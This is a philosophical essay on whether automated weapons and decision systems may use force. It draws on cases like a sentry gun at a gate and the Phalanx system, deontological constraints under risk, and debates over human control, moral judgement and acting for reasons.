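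### Soldiers' drills and split-second shots

If force were justified only when someone deliberated at the time, much human force would be unjustified too. Armies drill soldiers to return fire before they have time to think. A police officer may shoot a man less than a second after the man reaches into his jacket. Neither has weighed reasons for and against firing, yet few people think such shots are always wrong. The US Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that courts must allow for the split-second judgements that police officers often have to make. MacIntosh discusses a soldier who carries out a machine general's orders "almost robotically", following his training. He thinks moral control over the killing matters more than human control.

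A defender of the gun can say that the officer also deliberated earlier, during his training and when he chose to approach the man. American courts do consider earlier events. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer had stepped onto the sill of a car as it began to move and shot the driver moments later. The lower courts had considered only the moment of the threat, but the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider all the circumstances, including the events that led up to the shot.

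But a trained person can usually still hold back. An officer drawing his pistol may see that the man is holding a phone, and stop, even if nobody mentioned phones in his training. A well-drilled soldier can likewise notice a child or a white flag. The gun also holds fire under some conditions, but its designers have to provide for them through rules or training examples. Training a person therefore differs from setting a machine's parameters, because a trained person can still respond to things the trainers never thought of.

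How much this matters depends on the time available. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and longer to recognise something unexpected and stop a movement they have begun. An officer with three seconds can decide to hold back, but three-tenths of a second is too little time. The gun at the gate therefore doesn't replace anyone who could have thought it over and held fire, whereas the detention machine replaces a judge, who has time to deliberate. People who can respond to anything in a situation can also respond to things that should make no difference, such as the colour of the man's skin.

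### Phalanx in automatic mode

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy and several other navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. One radar searches for approaching objects and another tracks them. In automatic mode, the system can go from detection to firing without human action. Its computer works out an object's speed and course and checks them against set criteria. Broadly, the object must be approaching, travelling within a certain range of speeds and able to hit the ship. If it is, the gun fires, and the radar follows the target and the stream of bullets so that the system can correct its aim. *Warfare* groups Phalanx with the sentry gun because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react.

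The crew make their decisions earlier. The captain decides whether the danger justifies automatic mode, since the crew can instead run the system so that a person must authorise firing. The crew decide which directions the gun may fire in, and they can order it to hold fire. The gun does not check whether an approaching object is friendly, so the crew must also keep friendly aircraft out of its way.

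These arrangements can fail. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died. Both systems were there to protect ships, but using them close together created the danger.

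Phalanx is good evidence that deliberating in advance can be enough when the target is a missile. A missile has no right not to be shot, and in wartime few harmless things fly at a warship that fast. At a gate, however, the target is a person with rights, and harmless people often run too.

### What advance deliberation may miss

No set of rules can provide for every case. A man fleeing gunmen might run at the gate carrying his wounded daughter, and the software might classify the blanket around her as a weapon. A guard who got a proper look at them would understand, even without instructions for such a case. A defender of the gun can reply that the commander should choose a setting where surprises are rare, as Wood's commander does when he avoids bulldozers. This is easier on empty sea than beside a town. The designers could also make the gun hold fire in unfamiliar situations, but that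 helps only if the software can recognise them, and it would classify the father as an ordinary attacker.

MacIntosh also replies that designers might write rules for finding new rules, or let a machine learn from examples of people's moral reactions. He holds machines to much the same standard as Heller does, that of fallible people, so the argument again depends on measured error rates.

A second worry is that approving a class of targets is different from judging a person. The commander approved firing on people who run at the gate with what looks like a weapon, but made no judgement about this man. Human Rights Watch, in a 2016 report that Wood quotes, insists that humans control individual attacks and not just overall operations. Wood answers that the legal term "attack" can cover a larger operation as well as a single strike, and that nobody thinks it inherently wrong to fire long-range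 artillery or lay anti-tank mines. Someone who lays a mine cannot know which tank will drive over it.

That answer works best when belonging to the class settles whether a target is legitimate. An enemy tank is a military target whoever is driving it. But when the class is "people running with a long object" or "defendants who score eight or more", membership is only evidence about the individual. The commander has approved shooting people who are probably attackers, and the city has approved detaining people who will probably offend. The commander's approval justifies force against the man at the gate only if a probability can justify it, and planning further ahead does not settle whether it can.

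*The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. The title refers to functions that must stay under human authority, however capable machines become, because democratic legitimacy requires it. In a later article, Engin and colleagues say this core includes decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making such a decision, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards. Having a second machine check the first does not help, because the chain of authorisation still doesn't end in a human. They also think better machines make the problem worse, because as a system performs better, people face more pressure to defer to it and find it harder to second-guess.

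Engin and colleagues reject the reply that decisions made under human rules are human decisions. They define the core as decisions that people cannot specify adequately beforehand. When a machine applies a principle to circumstances that nobody anticipated, they argue, the people who wrote the framework did not make that decision. They cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose well-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars. They had not decided whether peace and quiet matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, so somebody has to decide when the child arrives. If a machine turns the child away, it is following the wording of the rule but not any decision the rule's makers made.

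This argument is persuasive about toy cars, but it doesn't cover every decision on the list of core decisions. A decision can involve coercion without being hard to specify. Suppose a judge sentences a man to ninety days and an automatic lock keeps his cell shut until the ninetieth. The lock restrains him by force, but nobody has to interpret anything. To cover cases like this, Engin and colleagues have to rely on their separate claim that accountability requires a person to take part in the act of deciding. Defenders of advance deliberation dispute that claim.

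Defenders can add that people often answer for harm they couldn't specify beforehand. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park must answer for the bite, though he had no idea whom the dog would attack. Engin and colleagues could correctly reply that answering for a risk is different from having decided the case. Defenders should therefore claim only that the commander decided to risk shooting somebody harmless, not that he decided to shoot the man with the tripod. That decision can count as deliberation about the use of force only if he knew what risk he was running.

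### What the commander would have to know

The commander needs to know the conditions in which the gun will operate, including who uses the road, at what hours, and what they usually carry. If a refugee camp opens half a mile away, his earlier deliberation no longer covers the people who come to the gate.

He also needs error rates from tests in similar conditions. Even if a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred trials without a wrongful shot are therefore compatible with an error rate of one per cent. If 1,000 harmless people approach the gate each month, that rate would mean ten wrongful shootings a month. Bringing the limit down to one a month would take 3,000 clean trials, and one a year would take about 36,000. The trials would also have to include people who behave oddly, because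 the gun is most likely to misidentify them.

The authorisation should expire. Wood holds that responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time, and a time limit also means that somebody has to decide again and can say no. The gun's authorisation might last one night. If a detention machine runs for years on a cut-off the council approved once, the council's deliberation no longer covers what the machine does. The council could decide every few months whether to renew the approval, after looking at how many of the people released had offended.

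Finally, people must be able to stop the system. Wood's off-the-loop weapons cannot be stopped after launch, although a short range and a timer partly make up for this. Those limits may be enough for a weapon that flies for an hour. A gun that guards a gate for months needs an off switch, someone with the authority to use it, and orders to do so after the first doubtful shooting, so that a shooting like that of the man with the tripod is less likely to happen again.

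These conditions would be easier to meet for the detention machine than for the gun, because testing the machine doesn't endanger people the way a live gun does, and the city can switch it off between cases. But the city also has less excuse for relying on advance deliberation alone, because it could test the machine carefully and also have a judge look at each case.

### What states require

American policy comes close to the view that people can deliberate in advance. Directive 3000.09, which the US defence department first issued in 2012, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. Under the January 2023 version, the latest that Wood and *Warfare* cite, trained operators must be able to understand the system readily, see its status and follow clear procedures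 for switching it on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, but only if they fire at objects, not people. Unlike the gun at the gate, Phalanx fits that description.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention's expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The group's 2025 draft text would require the people responsible for a weapon to be able to adequately predict, trace and explain its effects.

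At a review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord, binding or not, by 2028, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported. States had used the same word at the previous review conference in 2021, when they agreed to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) called that mandate vague.

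The US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, are in a dispute over whether an AI company may limit the military's use of its system. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted it for "all lawful uses". In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California overturned one designation in August (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

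The conservative site PJ Media reports in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because it considers current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without people. Better test results would answer that objection, so it is compatible with the view that people can deliberate in advance. The D.C. Circuit case was about procurement, and the judges did not have to decide when a machine may kill, but part of their ruling bears on who sets a system's limits. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training the model. Anthropic wanted some limits in place before any commander used the model,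 while the Pentagon wanted to make those choices itself.

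## Whether an optimiser can respect moral constraints

Even if the commander has tested the gun thoroughly, limited its operating hours and put someone in charge of the off switch, its designers need to know what it should try to achieve. Most people think there are ways of saving lives that nobody may use, even when the goal is to save as many as possible. Deontologists try to identify these ways, and a designer who wants the gun to avoid them has to express the answer in a form software can apply.

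### The tram driver and the man on the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can either stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto another where one man is working. She compared him with a magistrate who can prevent a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each could save several lives by killing one person, but the driver should steer towards the one man, while the magistrate must not frame anybody. Foot explained the difference by arguing that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, are generally stricter than positive duties to help. The driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he should kill as few people as he can. The magistrate can avoid killing anybody by refusing to frame the man.

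Judith Jarvis Thomson found a gap in this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Most people think he may throw it. In Thomson's footbridge case, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that would be wrong, although it too would kill one person and save five.

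Philosophers usually separate these cases with the means principle, on which harming someone as a means to an end is much harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. The large man's body stops the trolley, whereas the workman's death on the side track does nothing to help the five. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Aquinas, is an older and broader version. Under this doctrine, an act with a good effect and a bad one may be permissible if the agent intends only the good effect, does not use the bad one to bring it about, and achieves enough good to outweigh the harm. A tactical bomber who destroys an arms factory, knowing that some people nearby will die, may satisfy these conditions, but a terror bomber who kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering does not.

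Neither principle fits every intuition. In a 1985 article, Thomson imagined that the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would kill the five if the workman's body did not stop it. The bystander now seems to use the workman as a means, yet Thomson doubted that a few extra yards of track could matter so much. Frances Kamm answered that a person can act because an effect will occur without intending that effect. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front, and he is willing to do so because he knows the workman's body will stop it from coming round. Many readers find this distinction too fine to settle whether he may turn the trolley. In 2008, Thomson decided that even the original bystander may not throw the switch, because someone who would not give up his own life for the five may not give up another person's.

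Warren Quinn's version is the most useful for automated force. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), he distinguished two ways of deliberately harming someone for a purpose. In opportunistic agency, the agent takes advantage of the victim's presence, for example by using the large man to block the trolley. In eliminative agency, which Quinn thought easier to justify, the agent removes an obstacle or threat that the victim presents. Shooting an attacker at the gate is eliminative, because the guards would be better off if he had never come. So is detaining a man to prevent him from reoffending, but detaining him to frighten his neighbours would be opportunistic.

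The means principle is therefore a weak objection to the gun's ordinary work, but a strong objection to letting it save lives by any means. Suppose a runaway truck is about to hit the guardhouse and kill five people. In one case, the gun can shoot out a tyre, sending the truck into a ditch, where it will kill a farmer. In another, the truck's tyres are armoured, but the gun can shoot the driver of a passing van, which will then swerve across the road and block the truck. A gun that only minimises deaths will fire in both cases. A deontologist who accepts the means principle may allow the first shot but will forbid the second.

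### Penalties and hard limits

Designers could make the gun spare the van driver by subtracting a penalty from its score. Let V be the number of lives an option saves minus the number it takes, k the number of people it kills as a means, and λ the penalty for each of them. The gun then chooses the option with the highest value of V − λk. If λ is 10, shooting the van driver scores 4 − 10 = −6, and holding fire scores 0, so the gun holds fire. But if there are twenty people in the guardhouse, shooting her scores 19 − 10 = 9, and the gun kills her. It will kill her whenever there are more than eleven people inside. A penalty of 1,000 would only raise that number to 1,001. With any finite penalty, the gun will violate the constraint whenever the benefit is large enough.

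Moderate deontologists, who let constraints give way in a catastrophe, can accept this, because a large penalty for breaking a constraint gives roughly the result they want in this example. However, once the stakes outweigh the penalty, an optimiser must kill the van driver, whereas a moderate might say only that killing him is permitted. *Duty And Doubt* makes a related criticism of earlier attempts to combine deontology with expected-utility theory, which ranks options by expected value. Those attempts did not allow for permission to act suboptimally or for going beyond one's duty. A guard may throw himself in front of the truck to save his friends, but he doesn't have to. An optimiser that always takes the highest-scoring option has no category for optional acts like this unless someone adds one.

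With a hard limit, the gun first discards every option that kills someone as a means, then picks the best of the rest. It never shoots the van driver, however many people are in the guardhouse. This is what an absolutist wants, and it is easy to apply to a gun because the gun can always hold fire. It is harder to apply to a car, because a hard limit on hitting anybody would leave a speeding car with no permitted option if there were people in every direction. Its designers would then have to rank the violations, which means assigning weights to them again.

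Both designs also depend on the definition of k. If k covers everyone the gun's actions kill, the gun will not shoot out the truck's tyre either. If k covers only civilians the gun deliberately targets, someone has to explain what it means for a gun to target a person deliberately.

### One killing to prevent five

Suppose a militia near the post has captured six villagers and credibly threatens to shoot five of them unless the gun shoots the sixth. If k counts every killing of a harmless person that results from an option, no matter who does the killing, then firing counts as one violation and holding fire counts as five, so the gun will fire. Raising the penalty λ makes matters worse, because it increases the margin by which firing scores better than holding fire.

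The paradox of deontology is that, if killing innocent people is so terrible, it seems irrational to forbid a killing that would reduce the number of innocent people killed. In 1974, Robert Nozick wrote that a society could aim to minimise violations of rights, which he called a utilitarianism of rights, or it could treat rights as side constraints that limit what each person may do in pursuing any goal. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses this difference to test whether someone accepts a constraint against a type of act or merely thinks such acts are bad. Only someone who merely thinks they are bad will do one to prevent several more.

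The standard reply to the paradox is that constraints are agent-relative. Each person has a duty not to kill, rather than a shared aim of reducing the number of killings. So k would count only the killings the gun itself carries out. Tarsney's constraints are narrower still, since he thinks I ought not to lie now even if lying is the only way to avoid a situation in which I would certainly tell five equally wrong lies. On his view, k should include only violations in the present choice. Programmers can easily implement this, but they would still want to know why those are the right violations to count.

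Kamm explains the constraint by the victim's status. If it were permissible to kill one villager to prevent five killings, every villager would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If it is impermissible, all six have a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability. The five keep this status even while the militia is shooting them, because the militia is acting wrongly. Critics such as Shelly Kagan reply that people might equally have a valuable status as beings whom others must save, and that refusing to shoot the sixth villager lowers that status for everyone. It isn't obvious which status is worth more. Kamm's account therefore explains what people would gain from a constraint better than it proves that there is one.

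### A 1 per cent chance, a hundred times

In these examples the gun identifies harmless people with certainty. In practice it has only probabilities, which makes it hard even to say what an absolute constraint requires. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates this problem with a case that Tarsney reconstructs. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. You believe that you ought to kill a skier who is doing it on purpose, but that you must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. You don't know whether either skier is doing it on purpose or is unaware.

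In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers what an absolutist could say about such cases. If any chance of killing an innocent person rules out an act, nobody may ever shoot an attacker, and courts may not punish anyone, because nobody can ever be certain. If the constraint applies only when the violation is certain, it never applies. The natural compromise is to forbid an act if its chance of violating the constraint is above some threshold. Below that threshold, the consequences may justify the act.

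If the limit is 10 per cent and each skier independently has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both. Huemer finds this paradoxical because, if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, doing both ought to be acceptable.

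Machines make the problem worse because they repeat the same kind of decision many times. If each shot is allowed up to a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, 100 independent shots at that limit have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of killing at least one. Such a death becomes more likely than not after 69 shots. If the errors cluster, as they tend to when machines share software, the chance of at least one death may be lower, but the expected number of innocent deaths over 100 shots is still one.

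Tarsney solves this by judging each choice by itself, since he thinks constraints apply to the choice at hand. You may shoot both skiers because you make two choices, each within the limit. That holds even if you hit both with one bullet, provided you could have shot either alone. But if the only possible shot hits both, you face a single choice with a 17 per cent risk, and you may not fire. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive, because whether you may kill the same two people with the same bullet depends on whether you could have killed just one.

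His solution may help a human guard, who decides about each runner separately, but it does not help the commander, who makes one choice covering all the runners when he switches on the gun for a season in which it will fire 100 times. He is like the person whose only shot hits both skiers. Delegation may therefore be forbidden even where a guard with the same accuracy would have been permitted to fire each shot. Renewing the authorisation every night would divide the commander's choice into smaller ones, each perhaps within the limit, but that seems too easy a solution, since the gun would still shoot the same people.

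A stricter rule would limit the total risk across a series of shots. To keep the chance of killing an innocent person over 100 shots at 1 per cent, each shot could carry a chance of only about 0.01 per cent. Huemer argues that rules of this kind would close down the criminal courts. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the combined risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit. It is also unclear whose risks to add together. If everyone's count, a jury must demand more proof because other juries have convicted people elsewhere. If only one's own count, a juror who has already convicted someone whose guilt was slightly doubtful must demand more proof than the juror next to her. A gun under such a rule would eventually reach its limit and have to let the next attacker in.

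Another way is to limit the risk to each person, without adding up risks to different people. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend an approach like this on the ground that constraints protect individual persons, not collections of them. Neither skier bears the 17 per cent risk, because that figure combines the risks to both. The approach fits Kamm's focus on the victim, and it allows courts and commanders to act more than once.

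Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a just war, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the limit on the risk of killing an innocent is 10 per cent for each person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, since each resident faces only a 10 per cent risk. A defender of the limit could add a second rule against killing large numbers, but that would require adding up harms across people, which the individual approach was meant to avoid.

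Huemer argues that the doctrine of double effect often leaves the uncertainty in place. A person can be surer of his own intentions than of the results of his actions, but the doubt is often about who the target is. The gun targets the runner, so harming him is not a side effect, and a rule against intentionally harming the innocent still has to specify how likely he must be to be innocent before it applies. Restricting the rule to agents who intend to harm someone *as innocent* would not help, because a terror bomber could truthfully say that his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier.

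Huemer prefers to give up absolute constraints. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. This calculation is simple and still works when acts accumulate, but it again allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the constraint. An infinite W would prevent that, but any chance of a violation, however small, would then have infinite weight too. If every option carried some risk, the gun couldn't rank them.

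The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a middle way. Suppose the value of good consequences can approach 1 but never exceed it, however many lives an act saves, while killing an innocent person has a value of −10. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is sure to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an act with a risk of just under 10 per cent of doing so. A larger penalty makes the constraint stricter. The drawback is that as the value nears its ceiling, saving a million more people adds almost nothing, which makes an agent extremely averse to risk when things are already going well.

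Deontologists disagree about whether multiplying wrongs by their probabilities is consistent with their view. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that almost all absolutist theories can give plausible verdicts about risk with tools from decision theory. He and Lazar (2019) argue for this in a joint paper using orthodox expected-utility theory. Tarsney thinks that a theory loses most of what made it deontological if it multiplies wrongs by probabilities, and he tries to derive a threshold without that step.

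Tarsney's example is a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a football game. Keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom, so the possible results, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting without having promised, enjoying the game with a clear conscience, and keeping a promise. Let p be the chance that he promised. The chance of a result at least as good as the innocent game is p if he paints and 1 − p if he goes to the game. When p is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney calls this stochastic dominance. He thinks it irrational to choose an option that another one dominates, so the man must paint if he probably promised.

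The derivation does not require numerical weights on moral considerations, but its threshold of one half is very lenient. The threshold falls to 0.4 in a version where the man might not enjoy the game. Tarsney concedes that a judge who thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent should not feel free to punish him. He offers the result as a minimum restriction that other principles may strengthen. Applied to the gun, the one-half threshold forbids shooting a runner who is as likely as not to be harmless, which any sensible commander would already forbid.

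In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses the proposal that agents should ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. If the commander applied this to each shot separately, he could dismiss every risk even though he expects one innocent death in a hundred shots. He would at least have to apply it to the total risk over the whole period the gun is switched on.

Every workable rule permits some innocent deaths over a long enough run, including the rules that human guards and criminal courts follow, so nobody can object to the gun just because it will one day kill a harmless man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that institutions may need a different kind of principle. It cites Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the risk is part of an equitable social system that works to her advantage. A villager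 might accept the courts on these terms, but she has less reason to accept a foreign army's gun.

### A right without a duty

Suppose the designers settle all this and the gun never breaks its limits except by unlucky error. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether the moral principles that apply to people would apply to such a machine. She starts from the idea, which she calls Agency Without Duties, that an autonomous system can choose whom to harm but can't understand that harming is wrong, so it has no duty not to harm anyone. On the usual view, a person's right not to be killed corresponds to other people's duty not to kill her, and nobody violates the right without breaching the duty. If the gun had no duty to breach, it is hard to say how it violated the rights of the man with the tripod.

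Eggert accepts that the commander or the designers will often have had the duty and breached it. But she asks about cases in which the machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a breach by any human. She considers three answers.

According to the Bad Luck Approach, the machine's victim has suffered a misfortune, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert rejects this because being hit by a self-driving car seems unlike being hit by a trolley set in motion by the wind, and because victims of mere misfortune have weaker claims to compensation. The Thomsonian Approach adopts Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. It would give the victim a real grievance, but it faces Jeff McMahan's objection that a boulder or a tiger can't violate a right, since neither can be subject to a moral constraint. Eggert suspects that the approach would need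 a new category of agents that can breach duties but can't fulfil them.

Eggert's last candidate is the Moral Room Approach, named after John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Mahi Hardalupas adapted it to a room that produces moral decisions. A gun of this kind would behave as if it knew that civilians had rights. Eggert objects that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it, and that the gun would lack what she calls moral receptiveness, the ability to recognise moral reasons and care about them. This is a fair point about the gun's standing as an agent, but it gives the van driver no reason to prefer a gun without the rulebook.

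Agency Without Duties raises less of a puzzle if people can breach a duty without being at fault. McMahan's careful driver is blameless, but the pedestrian still has a claim against him because he chose to set the car in motion. The commander likewise chose to switch on the gun. If he had a duty not to kill harmless people with his equipment, and not just a duty to take care, then he breached it when the gun shot the man with the tripod, even if he had tested it perfectly. The puzzle remains for those who think a duty requires only reasonable care, because they have to say that the man had no complaint against anybody.

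Eggert also argues that an autonomous weapon must obey stricter principles than human soldiers do. Fear, ignorance or pressure may partly excuse soldiers who kill people with a right not to be killed, but nothing can excuse the weapon. The inference is doubtful, because an excused killing is still wrong. The same principle may therefore apply to both, even though people have reason to forgive only the soldier. Still, designers should not base the weapon's limits on what courts forgive in frightened soldiers.

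### Does handing over the act remove the wrong?

Eggert's Problem of Perverting Permissibility is more troubling. Part of what is wrong with pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people seems to be that the pusher treats him as a tool. Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If this part of the wrong depends on the agent's attitude, and a robot has no attitudes, then it is missing when a robot pushes the man. It would follow that people could make a forbidden act permissible by getting a machine to do it. That is hard to believe, but Eggert asks how it can be impermissible to put the robot on the bridge if it is permissible for the robot to push.

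Someone who installs the robot so that it will push people intends to use them, and his attitude is as bad as if he pushed them himself, just as a man who trains his dog to attack his neighbour isn't excused by the dog's innocence. The case is harder when a commander sets the gun to minimise deaths without ever thinking about vans, and the gun calculates that killing the van driver will save the guardhouse. At most, the commander foresaw that the gun might sometimes kill in ways he wouldn't like. He did not intend her death as a means. Under the doctrine of double effect, her death is therefore a side effect of his choice, which saving enough people could justify more easily than if he had shot her himself.

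Eggert suggests basing the constraint on the rights of the person harmed rather than the agent's attitudes, as with a weapon programmed never to kill civilians. This rule closes the commander's loophole because it forbids killing the van driver whatever anyone intended. As it stands, though, it is too broad and too demanding. It also forbids shooting the truck's tyre, since the farmer in the ditch is a civilian too. And because the gun can never identify civilians with certainty, the rule has to include a limit on risk, with the difficulties such limits bring.

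A narrower rule could keep the difference between the two cases without mentioning intentions, by forbidding the software to kill anyone whose presence its plan depends on. Designers could have the software check whether the plan would still save the five if the person it is going to kill were not there. Shooting the tyre still works without the farmer, but without the van driver there is no van to block the road. The rule would not forbid killing an attacker, because nobody would need saving from him if he were absent. It would forbid terror bombing even if the bomber says he didn't care whether his victims were innocent, because his plan depends on there being people in the city to kill. It would also forbid turning the trolley when the side track loops back, which Thomson thought permissible, but a designer might reasonably accept that error for a machine that kills.

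This test doesn't show that saving the five is worth the farmer's life, so a separate judgement of proportion is still necessary. It can also miss what the machine was aiming at. Eggert imagines an autonomous weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. If hackers had made it aim at the civilians, and it hit the factory by accident, she thinks the deaths were wrong. But the attack passes the test, because the factory would have blown up even without the civilians there. An army that looked only at how each attack turned out might leave the hacked weapon in service.

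A rule based on the victim's rights also needs someone who owes her the corresponding duty. The gun can't owe the van driver anything, so the rule in its software must be a way for people to fulfil their own duties to her. Eggert ends by treating delegation as a question about what responsible people owe one another. On this view, the van driver has a claim that the commander not switch on a gun whose software allows it to use her death, and he can't answer that claim by saying that nobody meant to kill her.

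## Acting for reasons and respecting the person harmed

Suppose the gun at the gate keeps to every limit its designers set, never mistakes a harmless person for an attacker, and shoots only people a human guard could permissibly have shot. Some philosophers still object that the gun does not kill for moral reasons, or perhaps for any reasons, and that the person it kills may have a claim to face somebody who understands what that killing means. Heller thinks nobody can refute objections like these, but we can ask whether the people who make them would accept what the objections imply about landmines and speed cameras.

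### Judgement without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two arguments against autonomous weapons, each meant to work without the other. The first is that deciding whom to kill in war takes moral judgement, which nobody can write down as a list of rules. A machine can only follow rules that somebody has written down, so it can't exercise moral judgement, however powerful it becomes.

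Philosophers with very different moral theories accept that moral judgement resists codification. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that "rules of conduct cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". W. D. Ross, who believed that there are several basic duties, thought that when duties conflict a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which is weightier. In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) reconstructs, but rejects, the argument that even a complete list of moral rules would not be enough, because applying the list takes a kind of deliberation that machines can't perform.

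The claim about machines is less secure. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face, yet software recognises faces because engineers train it on examples. Its code specifies how to learn from them, not what a face looks like. Likewise, a trained system might match human moral judgement even if nobody can codify it. Without a written standard, the commander could still only test the system on many cases and hope that they resembled the ones to come. This is a problem of evidence that better testing would reduce.

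Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* gives a version that depends less on rules. Sparrow, a philosopher, calls ethics a realm of meanings. Whether a killing is murder depends on concepts like intention, rights and legitimacy, and one can't grasp why murder is a great evil without the moral and emotional responses that surround it. He also rejects the common suggestion that a machine should call a human in hard cases, arguing that it would need the same capacity for ethical deliberation to recognise a hard case as to solve it. This seems too strong, since a medical student can often tell that a patient needs a specialist without knowing the diagnosis. But some hard cases look easy, such as a father running at the gate with a wounded child in a blanket, and the machine would not call a human about those.

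Even a machine with poor moral judgement might do better than soldiers overall. Skerker and colleagues distinguish mistakes by their source. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake. One who identifies his target correctly but hits a bystander because he is tired makes a practical mistake. One who knows all the facts and still thinks that destroying one truck justifies killing a family makes a moral mistake. When soldiers' mistakes are mostly empirical and practical, a machine that understands nothing about morality could wrongly kill fewer people than they do. The argument about judgement is therefore more a reason to keep machines out of places where moral mistakes are likely, such as a street where fighters shelter among families, than a reason to keep them out of war.

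### The racist and the sociopath

In their other argument, Purves and colleagues suppose that the machine's judgement is perfect. They imagine a racist who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's people. He obeys the law of war and kills only soldiers he is permitted to kill, but most of us think there is something wrong with sending him. In a companion case, a sociopath hates nobody but is unmoved by killing people. Sending him seems wrong too, even if he follows the rules as strictly as the racist does. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because, although it may kill the right people, it is not moved by their deaths.

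The argument depends on two premises. The first is that there is something wrong with sending an agent to kill if it will not do so for the right reasons. Skerker and colleagues trace this concern through the Christian just war tradition, in which Augustine and Aquinas cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as his actions. The second is that a machine can't act for reasons. On the main philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires a mind, because the agent must either have a belief and a desire that explain the act or take some fact to count in favour of it.

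Armies already enlist some sociopaths, because no screening catches them all. Purves and colleagues reply that accepting a few as unavoidable is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them, and that fielding autonomous weapons would be a policy. That seems right, but it is less clear that the cases show what they are meant to show. A commander would worry about a racist soldier partly because a man who hates the enemy may start shooting prisoners. The case stipulates that he won't, but that worry may still affect people's intuitions. To remove it, suppose we learn from a diary that a soldier who died long ago, and who never broke a rule, felt nothing when he killed. We might find him chilling, but few of us would conclude that he had wronged the enemy soldiers he shot.

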